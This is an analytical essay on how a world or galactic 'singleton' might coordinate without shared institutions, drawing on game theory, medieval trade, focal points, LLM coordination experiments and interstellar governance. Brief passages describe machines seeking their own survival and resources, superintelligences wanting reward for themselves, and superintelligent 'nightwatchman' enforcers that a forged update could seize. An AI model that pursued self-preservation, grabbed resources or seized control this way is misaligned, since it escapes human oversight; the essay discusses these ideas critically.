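If each of a million people has a 1% chance of being such a cheat, there will be about 10,000 cheats, and the number could easily be 100 higher or lower by chance. If one more person started cheating, nobody else could distinguish this from the usual variation, so nobody could respond to it, and everyone might as well cheat. Wolitzky and Takuo Sugaya proved that in a large enough anonymous population, even a tiny fixed chance that each person is such a cheat reduces cooperation almost to nothing, however patient the others are.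 Much the same happens if people can recognise their partners but rarely meet any of them again.

Gossip can solve this problem. If people can tell each new partner what they think of everyone else's standing, reports about a cheat spread quickly enough to deter him. This takes a lot of information, and the amount must grow with the population, but each piece is simple. A list of names marked "good" or "bad" would do, which is closer to a code than to a language.

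Kandori's second result works in a similar way. Everyone carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, which changes systematically according to what they do. With such labels, a community can sustain any outcome that benefits all its members. The theorem assumes that the labels are accurate, which is often the hardest part in practice. A seller on an online marketplace can leave with a bad rating and come back under a new name, so honest newcomers may have to accept worse terms until people trust them. On eBay, buyers and sellers used to rate each other, and sellers often gave bad ratings in revenge, so in 2008 eBay switched to rating only sellers. A company could make that change at once, but it is hard to see how millions of traders would have made it without a company in charge.

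People also have to be willing to put pressure on one another. Wolitzky describes research by Edward Miguel and Mary Kay Gugerty in rural western Kenya, where school committees in ethnically mixed areas were less likely to press parents who owed fees. Their schools had less money and worse buildings. Miguel and Gugerty thought that sanctions work within ethnic groups because members know more about one another and depend on one another more. Both a common language and family ties may contribute to this.

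### The merchants of Champagne

The law merchant of medieval Europe is the usual real-world example of an order without a central enforcer. In the standard account, traders developed their own commercial rules, applied them through their own judges and spread them across the continent. *Customary law as a social contract*, an article in this tradition, describes the result as an international legal system that did not depend on a state's coercive power.

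Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, tried to explain how this could work. Their example was the fairs of Champagne, in north-eastern France, where merchants from Flanders and Italy traded in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. A merchant could sell bad cloth there and be far away before the buyer noticed. The other merchants could boycott him, but only if they knew what he had done.

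In their model, no two merchants ever meet twice. Before a deal, each can pay a judge to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment against him. A merchant who checks and is then cheated can complain to the judge, who can award damages but cannot collect them. But the other merchants refuse to deal honestly with anyone who has an unpaid judgment, so a cheat who wants to go on trading has a reason to pay.

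In one of their numerical examples, an honest trade earns 1 and cheating earns 7. The check costs a third of the honest profit, leaving two thirds. If a merchant values each trade at 90% of the one before it, all his future trades are worth 6 to him today. The largest penalty he will accept is therefore 6, which is just enough to cancel the extra 6 he gained by cheating.

The judge needs only two signals to tell merchants whether someone has an unpaid judgment. Deciding who cheated is much harder, and the model avoids this problem by assuming the judge always discovers the truth. Milgrom and colleagues showed that merchants could sometimes defeat a judge who threatened to blacken their names unless they paid him. They thought it would be harder to stop a cheat from bribing the judge to hide an unpaid judgment.

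Historians have since cast a lot of doubt on the standard account. According to *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2011), the fairs had no private judges. The counts of Champagne ran law courts there, and by the 1170s they had begun to appoint fair-wardens. By the 1260s, the wardens could confiscate goods and imprison people. Town and church courts also heard merchants' cases.

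The wardens organised the boycotts. If a debtor had left Champagne, they wrote to the authorities of the town where he was staying. After at least three letters, they could threaten to shut that town's merchants out of the fairs. In 1299 they wrote to the mayor of London about a Florentine who owed money to a merchant from Prato. When the mayor replied that no debt was owed, they threatened to ban London's merchants rather than Florence's. The threat did not always get quick results. In the 1290s, London put the wardens off for seven years.

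Kadens (2015), in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, argued that merchants had little need for their own law. Local governments protected their rights, and brokers helped them deal with differing local customs. Kadens (2004) had earlier stressed that merchant custom might not have worked without police power. Dyble (2025), in *The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval Lex Mercatoria Thesis*, reports that archival research has found virtually no evidence of a universal customary law. In the Middle Ages the term "law merchant" was peculiar to England, where it nearly always meant special procedures for merchants' cases.

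*One More Time With Feeling* still defends the account, rejecting both the charge that the law merchant is a myth and the objection that private arbitration only works because states stand behind it. Milgrom and colleagues could also reply that their model doesn't need a private judge, since they allowed that he might be a local official and asked what he could do about a merchant beyond his reach. The wardens' bans relied on the same fear of losing future trade as the model does. This reply saves the model but gives up the claim that merchants could manage without public authorities, which made the case seem relevant to Bostrom's code. It seems safer to treat the fairs as evidence that boycotts can extend a court's reach than that they can replace courts.

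The end of the fairs also shows the limits of boycotts. Champagne came under the French crown in 1285. On 2 January 1297, during a quarrel with Flanders, royal officials arrested all the Flemish merchants at the fair in Lagny and sold their goods. Italian merchants faced repeated demands for money, and by about 1315 the fairs were in serious decline. Many merchants took their trade elsewhere, but this did not stop the king.

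Bostrom's code has the same weakness if its followers can punish only by withholding favours. A cheat who depends on his neighbours will suffer, but an outsider with his own food, factories and soldiers may not. The followers would have to be willing to fight for their code to have the first of a singleton's two powers, the ability to prevent threats to its supremacy. Fighting is a greater burden than shunning somebody, and each follower would prefer to leave it to the others.

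### When followers become an institution

Some economists would say that a community that punishes cheats is already an institution. Masten and Prufer (2014) note that scholars trying to explain how merchants managed without state enforcement have concentrated on "self-enforcing, nongovernmental institutions". If the word "institution" covers those, Bostrom's code needs a common institution, because its followers have standing rules and a means of enforcing them, and an institution arguably doesn't need officials.

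Bowles and Gintis (2001), in *Social Capital and Community Governance*, instead separate such arrangements from more formal kinds of government. They use "community governance" for small-group dealings that are distinct from both markets and states. A queue at a bus stop is an everyday example. People know the rule and glare at anyone who pushes in, and no one has a job that the others could not do. If a queue is an institution, almost any shared habit is one, and we learn very little from the claim that a singleton needs institutions.

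The narrower meaning of "institution", which requires roles as well as rules, seems more useful. People have a role when they decide or record things on everyone's behalf, as the judge does in the merchants' model. A self-enforcing code could do without such roles as long as its followers can see for themselves who has complied.

This becomes difficult because Bostrom also wants the code to be prescriptive enough to coordinate the whole world. "Never carry a sword" is easy to check. A code that also covers taxes, territory and dangerous research would be much longer, and honest followers would often disagree about whether someone had broken it. They would then punish people who had done nothing wrong and reward some who had. In the invented model, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 60% makes following the code a losing choice. The more a code prescribes, the more its followers need somebody to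 settle disputed cases, so they would have good reason to create a court even if the code had spread without one.

Followers could use machines instead of a court to do the checking. In a world full of sensors, software might judge most cases accurately without any officials. But if everybody relied on its verdicts, it would be doing a judge's job, and followers would need a way to correct its mistakes.

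### Cases nobody foresaw

Even if followers could see everything that happened, they might not know what the code required. *The search for a medieval Lex mercatoria* discusses a supposedly universal principle about paying freight for an unfinished journey. The principle is hard to apply when a ship sinks in a harbour halfway through the journey and another captain brings the dry half of the cargo home. Somebody has to decide what the merchant owes and to whom. Badges could show which captains were honest, but followers could not use them to state this question or give reasons for an answer.

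Customs don't settle such questions by themselves. As Dyble notes, historians have argued that people usually define a custom after the event, and in terms that suit one place. Merchants in two ports could sincerely follow the same code and give opposite answers about the freight. Each group would then regard the other as cheats, and a code that rewards only its followers could split into two.

Followers could avoid some of this with crude default rules. Under one such rule, whoever suffers a loss bears it; under another, whoever reaches a valley first may keep it. These rules would often be unfair, but people could apply them without a judge and, once they had learnt them, without much talking. A singleton needs control over only the major features of its domain, so a short, crude code might be enough for large parts of life.

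New threats are a much bigger problem for a code that nobody can discuss. Suppose it bans nuclear weapons, and then somebody discovers how to breed a deadly disease in a kitchen. Nobody may stop him if the code permits whatever it does not mention, but if it forbids all such things, followers also have to punish people who invent medicines. Followers need to be able to describe the new danger and agree on a new rule, and they cannot do that with a fixed set of signals if nobody has thought of the danger before.

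They would also have to adopt the new rule at about the same time. In the model with two rival codes, switching benefits you only when about half of the people you deal with have switched, and until then the reformers lose favours they would otherwise have received. They could announce a date for everyone to change, as Sweden did in 1967 when it switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. The Swedish government spent years preparing for that day and sent a leaflet to every household.

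## Shared values without contact

In Bostrom's boldest example, a singleton arises through a convergence of values. He doesn't say that the people who share the values have to talk to one another, or even meet. But there might be nobody to give them the instructions they need to coordinate. Swedish drivers all wanted to avoid collisions, and their government still had to tell them which morning to change sides of the road.

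Shared values might be enough because governments spend much of their effort getting people to do things they would rather not do. If everybody wanted money to go wherever it was most useful, taxes would need little enforcement. Each person could work out what best served the common values and do it. Nobody would have to bargain or give orders, so people would have much less need for a common language.

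Agents that share values but have no contact are a little like two doctors who come across a road accident. Neither doctor needs orders or pay to help, and they can work side by side without a shared language. But if there are two casualties, both doctors may go to the same one.

### The king, the emperor and Milan

King Francis I of France and the Emperor Charles V fought over Milan in the 1520s. Immanuel Kant later repeated a remark attributed to Francis, that he wanted what his brother Charles wanted. Both rulers held the value "Milan should be mine", and holding it more firmly made their conflict worse.

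Philosophers call such values indexical, because words like "I" and "mine" refer to whoever is speaking. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) gives the example of existing superintelligences that each want high reward for themselves. It might do them little good if people built another with the same preference. They might prefer a newcomer that wanted the existing machines to get high reward.

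Convergence can therefore produce a single agency only if the shared values favour the same state of the world whoever holds them, as "there should be less pain" does. The kind of convergence that is easiest to argue for does not meet this condition. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that machines with almost any final goal would try to survive and gather resources, since both help with nearly everything. But machines with different final goals would each try to control the resources themselves, so a universe full of them would be multipolar and probably violent.

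Indexical values cause less trouble if they are modest. Bostrom thinks people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. Francis and Charles might have lived in peace if each had wanted only one city and there had been plenty for both. But they would still have been two rulers who had to settle who got which city.

### Ten craters

Two agents that want exactly the same thing may still choose different ways of getting it. Suppose two robots land separately on a moon, each carrying half of a telescope, and both want only to get it working. Ten craters would suit it equally well. The first robot has picked one at random and is waiting there. If the second robot guesses, it has a 10% chance of going to the right crater.

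If the first robot can send one bit, which is a single yes or no, it can say which half of the craters to look in. The second robot then has five to choose from and a 20% chance. More bits divide the craters into smaller groups:

| Bits in the message | Different messages possible | Chance of meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 2 | 20% |
| 2 | 4 | 40% |
| 3 | 8 | 80% |
| 4 | 16 | 100% |

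Agents with a common goal may need only a very small code, such as these sixteen signals. But both robots have to label the craters and read the signals in the same way. If one numbers a row of ten craters from the north and the other from the south, the message "crater 6" sends the second robot to the one that the first calls crater 5. They would miss each other every time, which is worse than guessing. Players in the signalling games described earlier learn to read signals the same way by trial and error, but these robots can't do that because they get only one try.

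Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, studied the same problem with levers. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score a point if they pull the same one. If the levers are identical, the strangers can expect 0.1 points. But if one lever is worth only 0.9 points and the rest are still worth 1, both should pull the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can both single out. Choosing at random among the other nine would score them about 0.11 points on average.

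AI systems that had trained by playing with copies of themselves failed this test when Hu and colleagues paired them with strangers, because each had settled on a different one of the better levers. Systems trained by a method called other-play, which assumes that a partner may have scrambled the labels, all chose the 0.9 lever. Agents like these would prefer a slightly worse plan because others could recognise it.

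The method can leave more than one plan. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes a game in which two agents choose between two levers twice and see each other's first choice. Suppose both pull the left lever first. They could then plan to stay with it or to switch. Either plan works perfectly if both follow it, but they fail if one stays and the other switches. Most people would presumably stay, but the rules don't favour either plan.

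### What each one knows

The robots knew the same facts about the craters, but real agents would know different things. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed the theory of teams for such cases. A team, as Radner (2018) defines it, has members with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may act on different information. The economist Theodore Groves pointed out that a standard team has no incentive problem because its members have no conflict of interest. The members still have to work out who should find out what, and whom to tell.

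*Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (2024) includes a lever game of this kind. Three levers have different values, but each agent sees only inaccurate readings of those values, and the agents lose 2 points if they pull different levers. Suppose one agent's readings are 7, 6 and 3, and the other's are 4, 6 and 7. If each pulls the lever that looks best, they pull different levers and lose 2 points. If they exchange readings and average them, they get 5.5, 6 and 5, so both pull the second lever, which was neither agent's first choice.

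Sending messages also takes resources, so a team may sensibly skip those that wouldn't change anyone's decision. It can often use a code for the messages it does need, as it could for the lever readings. As with a moral code, though, its members would need a language to report dangers that nobody had foreseen.

### Grand Central at noon

The robots might have managed without a message. If both numbered the craters from the north, both could have gone to crater 1, expecting the other to think of it too. An option that people choose without talking, because each expects the others to find it obvious, is a focal point. The idea comes from Thomas Schelling. In a book first published in 1960, Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, reported putting puzzles like these to an "unscientific sample" of people, who won only if they gave the same answer:

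- Asked to name heads or tails, 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails.
- Asked to tick one of sixteen squares in a grid, 24 out of 41 ticked the top left one.
- Asked to write any positive number, two fifths wrote 1.
- Asked where they would meet somebody in New York, more than half chose Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon as the time.

On the grid, two people picked from this sample would both have ticked the top-left square about a third of the time, whereas two people ticking squares at random would match 6% of the time. Later experiments support Schelling. *Focal Points and Payoff Information* cites six in which labels worked very well for players whose interests coincided.

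Focal points only work if the same things seem obvious to everyone. Many of Schelling's respondents were Yale students. He explained in an interview (Steelman, 2005, *Thomas Schelling*) that they chose Grand Central as a meeting place because men and women in New England mostly went to separate colleges, so couples met in New York, where the trains came in. When he asked later students, they almost never gave that answer. If the obvious meeting place can change this much in one country within fifty years, civilisations around different stars may find very few of the same things obvious.

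They would at least share mathematics and physics, and could choose the largest crater or the coldest one, but they would still have to decide between size and temperature. Schelling found that people also look for something unique. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each went to a different one.

Language models offer a partial test, since they learn from human writing without having lived in any city. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When the instructions asked them to coordinate, the main group of models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, especially where the obvious answer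 depended on culture. More reasoning didn't help. One model often wrote a long justification and then picked the first option on a shuffled list. When the prompt asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans, the models matched or beat people. They seem to have had the relevant cultural knowledge but not to have applied it without that prompt.

Some theorists doubt that choosing a focal point is rational at all. Heads is the best choice only if the other player will choose heads, and that player faces the same problem, so the reasoning is circular. Colman (1997), in *Salience and focusing in pure coordination games*, answered with a psychological explanation and a justification that holds only under certain conditions. For a singleton, whether the method works matters more than whether it is rational, and it often works among people with a common background.

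### Choosing alike

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1983 that people who reason in similar ways can cooperate without talking, even when their interests conflict. He called this superrationality. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, explains it with a game for twenty people who all get the same letter. Each player can answer C, which gives the other nineteen $2 each, or D, which gives that player $5. Everyone gets $38 if they all answer C and $5 if they all answer D. But a player always gets $5 more by answering D, whatever the others do.

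A superrational player expects the others to reach the same conclusion she does, so she compares $38 with $5 and answers C. The players don't have to be perfect copies. If her answering C is evidence that each of the others is more likely to answer C by *x*, she can expect an extra 38*x* dollars. When *x* is above about 13%, this is more than the $5 she gives up.

The main objection is that her choice may be evidence of what the others choose, but it doesn't cause their choices. Their letters may already be in the post, and her choice won't change what is in them. Decision theorists still disagree about this. When Hofstadter tried a similar game with twenty friends, fourteen defected, so either they didn't reason alike or most of them did and reached the selfish answer.

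Superrationality might have helped Francis and Charles avoid a ruinous war, though it would not have settled who should have Milan. If they thought alike, each could have held back, expecting the other to do the same.

Agents that really have the same values have nothing to gain by defecting, and Oesterheld says that only coordination is left to solve. Thinking alike doesn't always help with that. If two identical robots meet in a tunnel too narrow for them to pass, and nothing tells them apart, they will both advance or both back out unless they choose at random. If each independently backs out with probability *p*, exactly one does so with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than a half.

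In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a related problem. One player, Alice, sees a cat or a dog. She can signal to Bob with a light, which uses no points, or give up 5 points to let him see the animal. They gain 10 points if Bob guesses correctly and lose 10 if he guesses wrong. Showing him the animal guarantees a net 5 points, so Alice should rely on the light only if she is more than 75% sure that he will read it correctly. In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean "cat" and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog", and each treated its own reading as the natural one.

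GPT-5.2 did worse when the instructions said that its partner was an identical copy. As Alice, it went from showing Bob the animal about 75% of the time to about 5%. Otherwise it turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, which gave Bob no information. Newer models were not reliably better. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 showed the animal more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol did so far less often than GPT-5.2.

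A short text of general principles for coordination did help. When Hayler and colleagues gave both players the same text, the players consistently chose the safe 5 points. They didn't have to talk during the game, but they needed a common language to read the principles beforehand.

### Cooperating with people nobody can reach

Oesterheld applied superrationality to agents who can never interact. He argued that the universe is probably vast and that some of its distant inhabitants may think about strange decisions much as people on Earth do. In his example, someone who cares only about reducing suffering lives where little of it remains. She can reduce it further and gain 1 unit by her own standards, or do 100 units of good by the standards of distant beings who also care about things like art. A distant art lover may face the opposite choice. If each one's choice to help is evidence that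 the other is more than one percentage point likelier to help, and the benefits are equally large both ways, both should help.

*Invitation to comment on a draft on multiverse-wide cooperation* explains that each party only needs to know beforehand that the other reasons similarly, and doesn't have to check what the other did. Oesterheld concluded that everyone involved should maximise the same weighted sum of all their goals. The telescope and garden machines made a similar bargain, but they could exchange descriptions of their goals and inspect the result.

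Distant agents would have to guess one another's goals and how to weight them. They would also have to care about places they can never visit, and their decisions would have to be similar enough for one to be evidence about another. Oesterheld thinks they can get at least weak evidence about what the others value. That may be enough to justify a favour that takes little effort, but it is a poor basis for governing. His scheme is also meant for agents whose values differ, so it would hardly be needed if Bostrom's convergence happened.

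### The cosmic host

In his 2024 paper, Bostrom discusses norms that very distant powers might share. He defines a "cosmic host" as an entity or set of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. Its members might be civilisations that span galaxies, superintelligent machines, the makers of a simulation that contains the Earth, or gods. He thinks a host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite.

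Bostrom doesn't call this group a singleton, and its members could be anything from hostile rivals to a fully unified power. They might come to have the same preferences, or start with different ones and still find common norms. Members in contact could develop norms as people do. Those without contact could predict one another's choices and take those predictions into account in making their own, much as superrational agents would. Even enemies might favour the same norm, as two countries at war may both wish that a strong arbitrator would end the fighting.

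A unified host might count as a singleton where its members could reach one another. But Bostrom thinks there may be regions that the host cannot physically reach and could influence only indirectly, by predicting how people there will behave and treating things they care about well or badly accordingly. This works only on people who have thought about the host and want to please it, so the host would not have the effective control over those regions that a singleton needs.

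The members would also have trouble agreeing on the details of their norms. Bostrom lists several ways they might share influence, including one vote per person, per civilisation or per joule of free energy. He warns newcomers against insisting on whichever seems fairest to them. But powers that couldn't communicate would have to guess which system the others had chosen, just as the second robot had to guess a crater.

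### Whether values converge

Bostrom suggests several ways values might converge. Sufficiently enlightened individuals may come to want the same things, as some philosophers have believed. Societies with AI advisers and the means to redesign themselves may drift towards the same values. Attempts to give machines good values might also nearly always fail in the same direction, so that civilisations that had never met would build machines with the same mistaken goal. He presents these as possibilities and offers little evidence that any of them is likely.

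*What can we say about the cosmic host?*, a post on LessWrong, similarly questions the assumptions that advanced minds would think alike and that aliens would have the motives Bostrom's picture requires. Bostrom himself argued in 2012 that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. This removes the simplest reason to expect values to converge, though something other than intelligence could still make them do so.

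Evidence from human societies is mixed. In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Joshua Jackson and Danila Medvedev compared survey answers from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that values had moved apart overall, most sharply on tolerance and self-expression, although neighbouring countries had become more alike. Every country has now abolished legal slavery, which was once common across much of the world. This convergence is poor evidence that societies reach the same values independently, because campaigners, treaties and the British navy had a lot to do with it.

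Bostrom argues that the lack of convergence so far is not strong evidence against future convergence, because technology is about to change the conditions in which people live. This seems fair, but uncertainty about how those conditions will change also makes it hard to argue that convergence is likely. A proper test would need several advanced civilisations that had developed separately, and only one is known.

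### Taxes and rivers

Even if values converge and the shared values aren't indexical, their holders would need the two powers in Bostrom's definition to count as a singleton. Schelling tested small versions of taxation and the allocation of territory.

In the tax puzzle, two players with incomes of $100 and $150 had to pay $25 between them. Each wrote down a share without talking, and if the shares came to less than $25, each had to pay the full amount. Five of the six richer players and seven of the ten poorer ones divided the tax in proportion to income, with the richer player paying $15 and the poorer $10. About 58% of pairs would therefore have agreed on this division.

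In the territory puzzle, two commanders each drew a line on a map for their troops to occupy, and they would fight if the lines overlapped or left a gap. On one side, 14 of 22 players drew the line along the river, and a similar share did so on the other, so about 40% of pairs would have avoided a fight by both choosing it. The fifteen players who did not choose the river drew fourteen different lines.

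These results are impressive for strangers whose interests conflicted. Agents with the same values might do better, but a singleton would need to do much better. Precedent could help agents who deal with one another repeatedly, because a border that has held for a year is the obvious one to keep. It would help little with new kinds of property, such as rights to a radio frequency, which have no past borders to keep and no natural ones such as rivers.

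The power to prevent threats is easier to have without communication, though it would be wasteful. Suppose ten groups with the same values detect a dangerous newcomer that one fleet could stop. If one group is clearly the closest, it can send its fleet. If not, each group can only send its fleet with some probability. To be 99% sure that at least one fleet arrives, that probability has to be about 37%, so the groups would send about 3.7 fleets on average.

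The cultures that already share values would also have to notice a newcomer in time. Bostrom's convergence applies only to sufficiently advanced cultures, and a culture might learn to build terrible weapons before it was advanced enough to share the others' values. The others might not have prepared for this if they had always agreed with their neighbours.

Shared values could therefore support a singleton if their holders were in contact. The holders would need far less enforcement than an ordinary state, but they would still need common labels, some rules for dividing things up, and a language for reporting unforeseen events. If they could never affect one another, shared values would not make them one singleton. Two planets out of each other's reach could have identical values, but neither could collect a tax or stop a war on the other.

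## A civilisation spread across the stars

Colonies around neighbouring stars could reach one another but could hardly hold a conversation. The nearest star to the Sun is a little over four light-years away, so a reply to a radio message sent there would take more than eight years to arrive. A signal needs about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, according to *Distributed Galactic Governance* (2025), a blog post about running a galaxy through automated probes. A question and its answer would therefore take 200,000 years, about two thirds of the time our species has existed. An uploaded mind running at a thousand times human speed would experience even the eight-year wait as eight thousand years.

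### Near enough to attack

Bostrom's rule is that separate singletons must be too far apart to affect one another, whether or not they can converse. Most colonies would be able to harm one another but too far apart to negotiate. If a colony 100 light-years away launched a fleet at Earth at 99% of the speed of light, Earth would see the launch about a year before the fleet arrived, but asking the colony what it wanted and hearing back would take 200 years. On a strict reading of Bostrom's rule, the Milky Way could therefore hold at most one singleton, since a power with enough time could reach any star in it.

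The expansion of the universe is carrying most other galaxies away from ours, and eventually no signal will be able to cross the gaps. Under the same rule, a singleton that had settled many of these galaxies would then become many singletons, even if nobody had rebelled or changed a law.

### Hanson's race

The colonisation race that worried Bostrom comes from a formal model in Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). In the model, colonists send out "seeds", small ships that land at "oases" such as stars. Each seed that survives the journey grows into a colony, which builds more seeds and launches them further out. Hanson assumed that colonists' values vary enough, and that colonists are independent enough, for them to try different strategies. He also assumed that nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, that the first seed to land keeps the oasis, that the process has gone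 on for a long time, and that technology has stopped improving.

Under these assumptions, the colonists at the front will be those whose strategy gives the highest speed they can keep up. Hanson wrote this as a problem of choosing the largest possible value of

*x* ÷ *T*, subject to *N* ÷ *A* ≥ 1

Here *x* is the distance from one colony to the next, *T* is the time between their foundings, *N* is the number of seeds a colony launches, and *A* is the number it must launch for one to survive on average. His first result is that *N* ÷ *A* equals exactly 1 at a stable front, so on average only one of a colony's seeds survives to found another colony, however much the first colony grows.

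An invented example shows why. Suppose oases are 10 light-years apart, seeds travel at half the speed of light, and one in a thousand survives. A new colony can build one seed immediately, and the number it can build doubles every 10 years. If it waits 100 years, it can launch 1,024 seeds, and about one survives. If it waits 110 years, about two survive, so its descendants double in number with every generation, but each step takes 130 years instead of 120. After ten steps, they are far more numerous but a century behind. Colonists who wait only 90 years spread faster still, but half of their lines die out at each step.

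The colonists at the front therefore turn all their growth into speed, and almost everything they build is lost in space. They would also put far more resources into tougher seeds. Hanson calculated that, if the risk is constant along the way, a million seeds that are twice as penetrating would do as well as a trillion plain ones. Halving the risk per light-year raises each seed's chance of survival from one in a trillion to one in a million.

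Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists use up whatever supports rapid growth and ignore resources that yield returns slowly, which may include most starlight. Those who fall behind hurry to catch up instead of building anything lasting. He hoped this might explain why the sky looks empty even if colonists once passed through.

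Bostrom's remedy removes one of the assumptions, because if a singleton could allocate the stars in advance, nobody would gain by getting there first. Hanson (2003) also thought that only something this drastic would work, writing in a mailing-list message that only unified control over the universe could take over evolution in the long run. Alliances might not be enough. Wei Dai suggested in 1998 that regions which coordinated internally would race only at their borders and leave their interiors alone, but Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long.

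The race may be less wasteful than in Hanson's model. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection acts over many generations. Ships that flew straight to distant galaxies would pass through only a few. Their builders might still race out of ambition or fear, but not because evolution had eliminated everyone else. It is also unclear how quickly anyone could turn a star's energy into speed. Colonists who care about happy lives could race as hard as the rest and settle down once the empty stars ran out, though they could not recover the resources they had used in the race.

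Hanson's *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) made the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. The difficulty for Bostrom is that somebody has to enforce the allocation, and Hanson had noted in 1998 that property rights seem especially hard to enforce against ships travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

### Orders from a centre

Like a world state, a government that sent orders to its colonies would need common institutions and at least a chain of interpreters. It would also need its messages to arrive in time. In January 1815, British and American soldiers fought the Battle of New Orleans two weeks after negotiators in Ghent signed a peace treaty, because the news was still crossing the Atlantic.

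Kevin Kohler, cited in Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe*, has pointed out that empires held together when messages took up to about three months to arrive, as they did by ship from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. A radio signal travels a quarter of a light-year in three months, and the nearest star is about 17 times that distance away. Nobody knows how quickly an empire weakens as the delay grows.

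The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* argues that distance would make central government difficult even within the solar system. A signal from Earth takes between 4 and 24 minutes to reach Mars, so a habitat with a broken airlock could not wait for instructions. Each settlement would need some authority of its own, and the article predicts many centres of authority that share technical standards but do not obey a single centre.

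A slow government might still handle problems that don't need a quick answer, such as reserving a star for settlement in 10,000 years' time. But it would have to punish anyone who went there early, and its fleet might arrive centuries after the offence. Trade has a similar problem. In Forethought's example, someone on Earth and someone in the Andromeda galaxy each promise to use resources for the other's benefit. If the one in Andromeda cheats, the news takes about two million years to reach Earth, and the cheater benefits from the other's honesty all that time.

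### A constitution agreed before departure

Ancient Judaism found a way to coordinate its festivals with fewer messages. According to The Space Review, runners from Jerusalem carried word that somebody had seen the new moon, which fixed the festival dates. Communities too far away to hear in time kept some festivals for two days, to be sure of including the right one. Later, a calendar that anyone could calculate replaced the runners, so communities from Spain to Persia could work out the same date independently.

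Colonists could similarly agree on a constitution before they leave and apply it themselves. They would need a rich common language to negotiate and write it, and each colony would need its own courts, but the colonies would not have to share any working institution afterwards. This might work well for simple rules such as "No colony may launch ships towards a star on another colony's list", which is nearly as easy to apply as a calendar.

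People are hard to predict, so a shared constitution may not cover every dispute between colonies. Suppose it gives each star to whoever lands there first, and two colonies land on different planets of the same star in the same month. The constitution has no rule on whether the first to land gets every planet or only its own, and each colony's court rules for its own side. If the colonies are 10 light-years apart, every exchange of arguments takes 20 years. The American constitution had no rule on whether a state could leave the union, and an army settled the question after several states tried to do so in 1861. Colonies would have no common army nearby, and sending one might be useless if defence is much easier than attack across such distances.

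Settlements around different stars could reduce disagreement by carrying copies of the same digital judge. Given the same facts, the copies would reach the same verdict without communicating. But they would hear different cases, and if they learnt from experience, their judgements would gradually diverge. A judge that never learnt would stay the same but be less useful in unforeseen cases.

Amending the constitution would be possible but very slow. For a new rule to take effect everywhere at once, it would have to be announced early enough for the signal to reach the most distant colony first. A vote across the whole Milky Way would take at least 100,000 years to collect and announce, even if the votes were counted at the centre of the galaxy.

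### An enforcer on every ship

Forethought's essay, published in August 2026, proposes to send the enforcement along with the colonists. Every probe leaving the Solar System would carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman", named after the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea of a state that protects people and property and does little else. The proposal develops a suggestion in a supplement to *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario. It would work roughly as follows:

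- The nightwatchman keeps a decisive strategic advantage within its colony, partly by watching heavy industry and the building of new AI systems.
- It lets no probe leave without a copy of itself, and none that breaks the rules against racing.
- It stops the inhabitants from doing a few forbidden things, such as seizing other people's stars, creating suffering on an enormous scale or endangering the rest of the galaxy.
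- It otherwise leaves them to govern themselves, though it might also enforce contracts between stars or collect a tax for common purposes.

A nightwatchman at each star would deal with Hanson's race where it starts, because the nightwatchman would already be there when somebody built a launcher. The nightwatchmen would not have to talk to each other, because they would already have the same rules. Each would have to understand the people around it, as a machine ruling a single planet would, but people at different stars would not need a common language.

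Some disasters could endanger everyone, however far apart the colonies are. JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, lists self-replicating machines, strange matter and vacuum decay, in which a bubble of altered physics would spread at about the speed of light. He argues that one of many independent colonies would almost inevitably cause such a disaster unless a very widespread and effective system of government prevented it. His conclusion depends on unsettled physics. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that anyone could ever trigger vacuum decay deliberately.

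If such weapons are possible, the nightwatchmen have to be almost perfect. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars. If each had a nightwatchman with a one in a billion chance of ever failing, about 100 of them would fail. Identical machines might also share a hidden fault. Forethought considers using several designs to avoid this, but more designs mean more chances that one is faulty. If each design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, a single design leaves a 1% chance that the whole system fails, while ten independent designs leave nearly a 10% chance that some part of it does. Ten designs would still be safer than one if a failure harmed only its own colony, but not if any failure could destroy everything, in which case a single design would be safer.

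The nightwatchmen would still need to receive messages about new dangers. Forethought wants legitimate authorities to be able to update the rules, for example if somebody discovers a new way to destroy the universe. Those authorities would be a common institution, and they would need a language rich enough to describe the discovery. They would also need a way to prove that a message came from them, since a forged update could give its sender control of every nightwatchman that accepted it. Forethought expects such discoveries to be rare because most of the science would be finished before anyone left. If so, the nightwatchmen could manage with almost no contact, though this assumes a lot about how complete science could be by then.

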